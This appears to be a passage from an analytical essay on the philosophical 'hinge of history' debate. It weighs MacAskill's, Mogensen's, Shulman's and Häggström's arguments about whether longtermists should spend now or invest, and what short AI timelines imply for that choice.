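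Much of this repair is already in MacAskill's chapter. In his value-of-information example, we have a 60% chance of deciding correctly and a future person has an 80% chance. The future person chooses using their own evidence, and we use our beliefs to judge what that choice is worth. He applies the same method when the options may change. Suppose our best option is worth 1, and a future person's best option will be worth either 2 or 0.5. If the chance of 2 is 50%, the average is 1.25 and we should pass the resources on. If the chance is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and we should spend the resources ourselves.

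So the chapter already handles factual ignorance in the way Mogensen suggests, though the definition's wording obscures this. MacAskill also says that better moral knowledge makes people more influential, which fits the repair. The repair adds the explicit assumption that the person is trying to do the most good. The forum post contains a similar assumption, that the resources go to a longtermist altruist.

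That assumption is hard to apply to the past. In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Carl Shulman, who advises longtermist donors, pointed out that earlier periods had no community of longtermist altruists. We have to imagine one, and the result depends on the moral outlook we give its members. If we give an altruist in 1600 our own outlook, moral progress no longer explains why we have more influence than they did. If we leave them the outlook of their time, they may think they can do the most good by suppressing heresy. MacAskill agreed that the counterfactual was tricky and said he might be trying to make one concept cover too much.

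A further difficulty is that moral progress, the driver MacAskill considers most important, is the one we can least safely project into the future. If we judge everybody's choices by our own values, people who share those values will tend to score best, so the past will seem to improve as it approaches us. The same method would give future people lower scores if their values moved away from ours, unless we thought they were getting closer to the truth. MacAskill acknowledges in the forum post that this depends on one's view of ethics. If the right values are simply one's own, the Victorians had reason to act on theirs at once rather than leave the decision to us. He is more sympathetic to moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, and so expects later people to know better.

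The repair also leaves out the restriction to direct expenditure, since a past person who wanted to do the most good might have chosen to invest. Mogensen suggests imagining that they wanted to do the most good they could through direct expenditure. This is an odd goal to attribute to anyone, but he doesn't think that is a decisive objection. He is more worried that he doesn't know what direct expenditure is.

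### What counts as investment?

MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment. But he also says that people in 1600 had worse opportunities than we do, except perhaps for the chance to shape the values of their time, possibly through religious institutions, with effects that might last very long. This seems to treat changing people's values as direct expenditure, although he counts turning people into altruists as investment.

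Mogensen grants that this is not strictly a contradiction, since you can persuade people to abolish judicial torture without turning them into impartial altruists. But he sees no reason to draw the line there, and other cases are just as unclear. For example, it is unclear whether investment includes spending money, rather than time, on recruiting altruists, or giving existing altruists more power without adding to their number.

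A natural way to settle such cases is to define investment as using resources for the sake of a distant rather than an immediate benefit. Mogensen argues that MacAskill cannot use this definition, because longtermists act mainly for the sake of distant benefits. Preventing a pandemic so that people can exist in a million years would count as investment, and so would almost everything else a longtermist does. Opportunities to shape the far future would then add nothing to a time's influence. The definition would also immediately imply that longtermists should put investment first, whereas MacAskill thinks that an especially influential present could justify spending now.

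Commenters on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* had already noticed the problem in 2019. One called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies" (punting means leaving decisions to later people). If humanity survives, later people can decide everything else, so the commenter asked why preventing extinction should be treated as the alternative to punting. Another commenter answered that preventing extinction benefits all future generations directly, whereas punting works mainly through the people who live at the most influential times.

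This answer is probably the best definition available to MacAskill. It counts preventing extinction as direct work and a fund for some future crisis as investment. It also puts Mogensen's unclear cases in the same category, since recruiting altruists and giving them more power both matter mainly because of what those altruists later do. The first commenter found it precise enough, but wondered whether any real activity would count as punting.

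Many activities both exert direct influence and pass resources on. A different commenter pointed out that the founders of the world religions were building movements, which MacAskill counts as passing resources on. Yet he had listed the period when those religions formed among the most influential times in history. MacAskill conceded that the distinction was "not as crisp as would be ideal". He said that spreading a religion almost always combines the two but is closer to passing resources on, and that he should take the period off his list. The footnote in the later chapter nevertheless mentions religious institutions as a possible opportunity for direct influence in 1600.

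Whether influence has risen depends partly on the classification. If founding a lasting religion is direct expenditure, some people in antiquity may have been more influential than anyone today, provided they could foresee enough of what would follow. If it is investment, the rising trend is easier to defend, but then much of what longtermists do now, such as persuading people to care about the far future, does not count towards our influence either.

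### Is spending better than investing?

"More influential" could mean that direct spending does more good at one time than at another, or that it has a greater *advantage over investing* at one time than at another. Mogensen argues that MacAskill needs the second meaning, because his question is whether to spend or invest, but that his historical comparisons use the first. The chapter supports this reading, since MacAskill writes there that when he calls earlier generations less influential, he means that they could do less good by direct spending, not that they would have done less good by investing.

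Mogensen asks us to suppose that the value of investing has risen exactly as fast as the value of spending. With invented figures, this might look as follows:

| Time | Good done by spending a unit directly | Good done by investing a unit | Advantage of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1970 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Today | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Direct spending does ten times as much good today as it did in 1600, so influence has risen steadily in the first sense. But spending and investing have always been equally good, and if that pattern continues they are equally good now, so this rise in influence gives us no reason to save.

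MacAskill could reply that the columns are not independent. Money invested in 1970 does good when somebody spends it later. If it kept its value and somebody spent it today, each unit would do 10 units of good, so investing in 1970 was worth 10 and not 5. The table can be right only if people in 1970 should have expected to lose about half of what they saved, through theft, bad management or heirs with other aims. In general, if a fraction *r* of the original resources reaches later people, counting both growth and losses, investing is better than spending when

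*r* × (value of direct spending later) > value of direct spending now.

So if influence keeps rising and savings at least hold their value, the trend does favour saving.

This reply weakens Mogensen's example but does not remove his objection. Large losses are easy to imagine, especially over the centuries since 1600, and if they are large enough, the trend is no evidence about whether to save. MacAskill limits his conclusion to people "who we can pass resources on to", but neither of his premises is about how much of the resources would reach them.

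### Was 1960 a better time than today?

Shulman doubted that direct influence had been rising. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill claimed that a few decades ago an altruist would not have thought of the risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman replied in the comments that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers of computing had discussed a possible AI disaster, and that people had feared engineered plagues since the early twentieth century. He said altruists at the time could have worked on the theory of AI alignment or on better arms control for biological weapons. MacAskill conceded that his claim was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong", though he wasn't sure that an altruist in the 1950s would have picked AI to work on.

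Shulman's main point was that returns diminish, so the first people to work on a neglected problem can usually do more with extra resources than those who join later. Smallpox eradication, for example, did far more good for its cost than the global health work that donors fund today. Founding the field of AI safety or population ethics also does more good per person than making an established field 1% larger. Shulman therefore thought it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than today for an extra altruist to reduce long-run existential risk, even without hindsight. He expected each longtermist's influence to fall further as more people become longtermists.

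He gave two more reasons to expect influence to decline. As the population grows, each person has a smaller share of the total influence. And an early extinction or lock-in would leave later people with nothing to decide. If such an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰).

MacAskill called these considerations powerful and said that he should have included them in the post, but he did not think they settled the matter. Living in a small population doesn't make people influential if they have no important decisions to influence or don't know how to influence them. If we will do no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" until we have computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people will live in a very populous future. In the chapter, he accounts for the risk that extinction or lock-in comes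 first with a discount rate separate from influentialness. That is a legitimate way to divide the calculation, but anyone deciding whether to save still has to include the risk.

If Shulman is right about 1960, the present is not the most influential time ever, but the case for acting now may be stronger. MacAskill says in the forum post that a steady fall in influence would be a good reason to think the present more influential than any later time. However, the main opportunity Shulman saw in 1960 was to build new research fields, and MacAskill could classify some of that work as investment. Whether influence has risen or fallen since 1960 may then depend on what counts as investment, a distinction Mogensen found unclear.

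## What does the dispute imply for the urgency of work on AI risk?

MacAskill, who doubts the hinge of history hypothesis, argues that anyone who can't believe that we are among the most influential people ever must also reject an account of superintelligence he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On that account, the arrival of superintelligence decides how the rest of the future goes, so if it arrives in our lifetimes, no later time can matter as much.

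The inference is valid, but it is evidence against a combination of claims. In a podcast interview by Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, MacAskill distinguished the claim that one short period largely determines how the future goes from the claim that this period is now. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* he included the further condition that people can influence the outcome. Someone who doubts the hinge of history hypothesis could reject any of these claims. They might think that superintelligence will be decisive but is five centuries away, or that it is close and nobody can steer it. On either view, work on AI risk is less urgent, although superintelligence may be as dangerous as Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear.

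In 2019 MacAskill thought it between 0.1% and 1% likely that this is the most influential century. If the Bostrom-Yudkowsky account would make this the most influential century, he could not consistently give more than a 1% chance to that account coming true this century in a form that people can influence. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at about 10%. Such a catastrophe would leave later people with almost nothing to decide, so the two estimates are compatible only if people today can do very little to prevent it, or if some past century was even more influential. Accepting an argument about priors could therefore mean cutting Ord's estimate, which he reached by thinking about AI, by a factor of ten or more.

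If Mogensen is right, that is no longer a reason to discount the risk, but he gives no other reason to think the risk is high or low. He cites Bostrom and Ord among those who think we live at a time of unprecedented danger, but he does not assess their arguments, and he remarks that the writers MacAskill criticises are even less clear than MacAskill about what they mean by importance. A reader who had cut their estimate of AI risk from 10% to 1% because of MacAskill's argument should go back to 10%, but one who was at 1% for other reasons, such as doubts about whether AI systems will ever have goals of their own, should stay there. Even a successful defence of the hinge of history hypothesis would not show that AI in particular is dangerous, since the time of perils view could rest on engineered pathogens alone.

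### What a small credence is worth

Patient longtermists think that the best opportunities probably lie in the future and that we should mainly build up resources for them, while urgent longtermists think we should mainly act now. 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism* describes Benjamin Franklin as arguably an early adherent of the patient view, and counts MacAskill's case against the hinge hypothesis among the main recent arguments for that view. But MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that whether to spend or save depends only partly on how influence varies over time. In the forum post, he also thought it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if the hinge hypothesis were true, whether their credence in it was 30% or just 0.1%.

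A simple example shows what such a credence is worth. Suppose that investing a sum makes it seven times as large, as a share of the world economy, by the time somebody spends it. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a unit spent now does *k* times as much good as a unit spent later, and a 99% chance that the two do equally well. Counting the good done by a unit spent later as 1, investing is worth 7. Spending now is worth

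0.01*k* + 0.99,

which is more than 7 only if *k* is above 601. In general, with a credence *p* and a growth factor *g*, spending now wins if *k* > 1 + (*g* − 1)/*p*.

| Credence that now is the special time | How many times as effective spending now must then be |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,001 |
| 1% | 601 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 30% | 21 |

MacAskill believed in 2019 that many longtermists would give the hinge of history hypothesis a probability of more than 30%, which would make spending now easy to justify. His own estimate was lower, and would justify spending now only on an extraordinary opportunity.

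*k* compares two times at which longtermists might act, and a future of 10²⁴ lives raises the value of acting at either, so the number of lives at stake doesn't by itself put *k* in the thousands. The forum post uses the enormous stakes to argue that a 0.1% credence could be enough, but it compares reducing the risk of extinction with helping people in the short run. Saving for a later attempt to reduce the risk has the same stakes as acting now. For *k* to be very large, later efforts must be much less effective, perhaps because most of what matters will already be settled by then.

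The example also leaves out risks that could change the answer. The factor of seven assumes a return one percentage point above economic growth for 200 years. If there is a 1% chance each year that the fund is stolen, seized or captured by people with other aims, its expected share of the economy after 200 years is about 98% of its starting share (1.01²⁰⁰ × 0.99²⁰⁰), and spending now is better even if the present is not a hinge. The risk of a catastrophe or lock-in before anyone uses the money has a smaller effect. If that risk is one in six, Ord's figure for total existential risk this century, the expected value of investing falls from 7 to 5.8, and the threshold at a 1% credence falls from 601 to about 480.

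Diminishing returns make an all-or-nothing answer unlikely. The first million dollars spent on a neglected problem may meet the threshold even if the hundredth million does not. An altruist with a 1% credence could therefore reasonably fund the best AI safety projects and save the rest. This fits the forum post, where MacAskill says the most obvious implication of his view concerns how longtermists divide their resources.

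### Two weaker claims

People who want to defend urgent work on AI could make a weaker claim, that ours is an enormously influential time even if it is not the most influential. MacAskill replies that money could still go to the more influential time. He also argues that the weaker claim doesn't fit the Bostrom-Yudkowsky account, because if the arrival of superintelligence decides everything afterwards, it can't be just one of several very influential times. He adds in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* that, before we consider any evidence, our time is only ten times as likely to be among the ten most influential as to be the most influential, which is still very unlikely.

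He is right about that account, but work on AI risk does not depend on it. Someone might expect advanced AI to pose a serious danger this century that is cheap to reduce, and also expect other serious dangers later. They would still need to explain why they should not save their money for the later dangers, and they could fairly answer that they would be likely to lose it before then.

The other fallback is that we are the most influential people of the next thousand years, since our money probably can't reach anyone later. MacAskill replies that the Bostrom-Yudkowsky account is again inconsistent with a claim this modest, and that knowing how influence varied in the past helps us predict how it will vary. He adds that we can't be certain money won't last longer than a thousand years, and that even a tiny chance that a fund survives and comes to own a significant part of the world's wealth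 could have great expected value. He also thinks that living on one planet in a period of fast growth doesn't distinguish us from people a century or two from now.

The last reply matters most because it makes the prior much less of an obstacle. A donor chooses between periods, and if we divide the thousand years into ten centuries, a uniform prior gives ours a 10% chance of being the most influential. Raising that to 50% takes a Bayes factor of 9, compared with 10 million for MacAskill's original hypothesis. Good evidence that advanced AI will arrive this century rather than in one of the next nine might be enough, if its arrival is likely to be the decisive event.

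### Acting as if this is the hinge

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reaches a similar conclusion about the full hypothesis in a chapter on patient and urgent longtermism in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he argues that some events, such as a species' first ventures into space and its first advanced AI, are so momentous that the hinge is likely to fall near them. He takes our closeness to both as strong evidence for the hypothesis, perhaps enough to offset most of its tiny prior probability. The post credits Buck Shlegeris with a related point in 2020, that we should be surprised to be so early in history, but once we accept that we are, being at the hinge is not very unlikely.

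The reasoning is the same as in the argument from being born early, but the arrival of advanced AI identifies our own time much more narrowly. If there is a 10% chance that influence peaks when advanced AI first appears, someone who learns that they live at that time can assign a 10% probability to living at the peak, however many people come later. This is a good answer to MacAskill's prior, but it relies on judging that advanced AI is arriving now and that its arrival has a fair chance of being decisive, and neither judgement can come from a prior.

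Häggström also argues that nobody should be confident about how to reason from one's place among all observers, which limits what we can conclude from the prior. If there is a 10% chance that MacAskill's method is wrong and that a better one would give a 10% probability that we live at the hinge of history, the overall probability is at least 1%, however low his method puts it.

The post then argues that we should act as if the hypothesis were true even if we think it is less than 50% likely. We may lose the future if we wait and this is the hinge, whereas acting when it isn't would waste some resources but may leave us thousands or millions of years to save for the real one. The post compares this to buying insurance, and admits that skipping the question of whether the hypothesis is true feels "a bit like cheating".

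The asymmetry is weaker than it looks. If the real hinge comes later and savings can last until then, spending now means having a seventh of the resources at the hinge, and that mistake could also lose the future. The post concedes that it would be very bad to spend everything a few decades before the hinge. A commenter adds that if later generations reasoned the same way, nobody would ever build up a large fund. The post does not say how low a credence would be too low, but suggests simulating many possible futures to find the threshold. In the simple example above, the threshold depends on *k*. A 1% credence is enough to justify spending now if acting at the hinge is a thousand times as effective, but not if it is a hundred times as effective.

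### What changed MacAskill's mind

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described his earlier scepticism as an "outside view", in which one starts from the fact that we could have lived at any time and expects broad trends to continue. People who take an inside view instead try to understand the particular mechanism at work. Since writing the article, he had informally compared the two approaches, and he thought that people taking the inside view had predicted better. For example, they had taken exponential growth seriously in the first weeks of COVID-19, and had made good predictions about vaccine timing, solar power and AI scaling.

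He also thought that the evidence about AI had improved greatly. AI models were doing fairly well on tests of machine learning research, the ability most important for AI to speed up its own development. He argued that progress should be unusually fast over the next five to ten years because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, but acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, did not share many of his views.

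MacAskill objected in 2022 that fast economic growth could not distinguish our time from the next century or two. The argument from spending avoids this objection because a single surge of investment is specific to a particular decade. The argument from track records is less convincing. MacAskill regretted not having kept a formal record, and successfully predicting the spread of a virus is little evidence that someone can judge which century matters most.

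MacAskill now regards the coming years as one of the most critical periods humanity has ever faced, and he has reorganised his research around that view. It is close to the first of the weaker claims he once rejected. However, he did not give a new probability for the hinge hypothesis or withdraw his argument about priors.

In his 2022 chapter, MacAskill complained that the case for the hinge consisted of informal arguments, mostly without data or trend extrapolation. His later paper with Fin Moorhouse, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), extrapolates trends at length. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Computing for running the models was also becoming cheaper and more plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that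 if these trends continue until AI does as much research as humans, AI's contribution will then grow at least 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% a year for human research effort. They conclude that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

### What rapid AI progress can show

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse allowed for some slowing of these trends. They estimated that the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the power supply, probably within a decade. If algorithms kept improving in proportion, the combined increase would be ten-million-fold. Over a decade, that is about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold a year up to 2025.

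Ord says in the podcast episode *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities, but he considers the possibility credible enough to justify preparing now. He favours a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, along with work that would be useful whether human-level AI arrives next year or after 2040.

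Trends like these are evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, and on that question they answer much of MacAskill's complaint. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, fourteen years from now, and longtermists have to use their money before then, a return one percentage point above economic growth raises the money's share of the economy by only 15%. At a 1% credence, the threshold for spending now then falls from about 600 to 16. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for saving over centuries, even for someone who still thinks we are unlikely to be living at the hinge of history.

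But we can't infer from growth in computing power whether advanced AI will settle anything permanently, whether anyone can change the outcome, or whether an extra researcher or dollar does more good in 2026 than in 2030. Rapid progress could even favour waiting a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. If that continued for five years, the same money would buy 100,000 times as much AI labour of a given quality, a much larger gain than the sevenfold one from two centuries of investment. This is a strong argument for delaying research that AI will soon be able to do.

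The paper's case for acting now therefore depends on tasks that can't wait. It argues that some dangers will arrive before there is a superintelligence we can trust to deal with them, and that some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people start on them before the explosion. MacAskill also told 80,000 Hours that he found the seminars for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* frustrating in 2012 and 2013 because the subject seemed too speculative to have much impact, but that the work turned out to be enormously influential. This is a single success chosen with hindsight, but it is some evidence of what early work can achieve.

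Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) also recommend roughly this task-by-task approach in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*. They test six existing definitions of the hinge and a new one based on decision theory, asking whether each gives human agency a central place, bears on decisions and has implications for the use of resources. None fully meets all three criteria. They conclude that present existential risks deserve urgent attention whether or not this is the most critical moment in history, and that studying particular risks and decisions is more productive without the concept of a hinge. A donor who drops the concept must still compare giving now with giving later, but the comparison becomes more manageable. For example, an agreement to share power may be impossible to reach after the explosion, while some technical research may be much cheaper in 2030.
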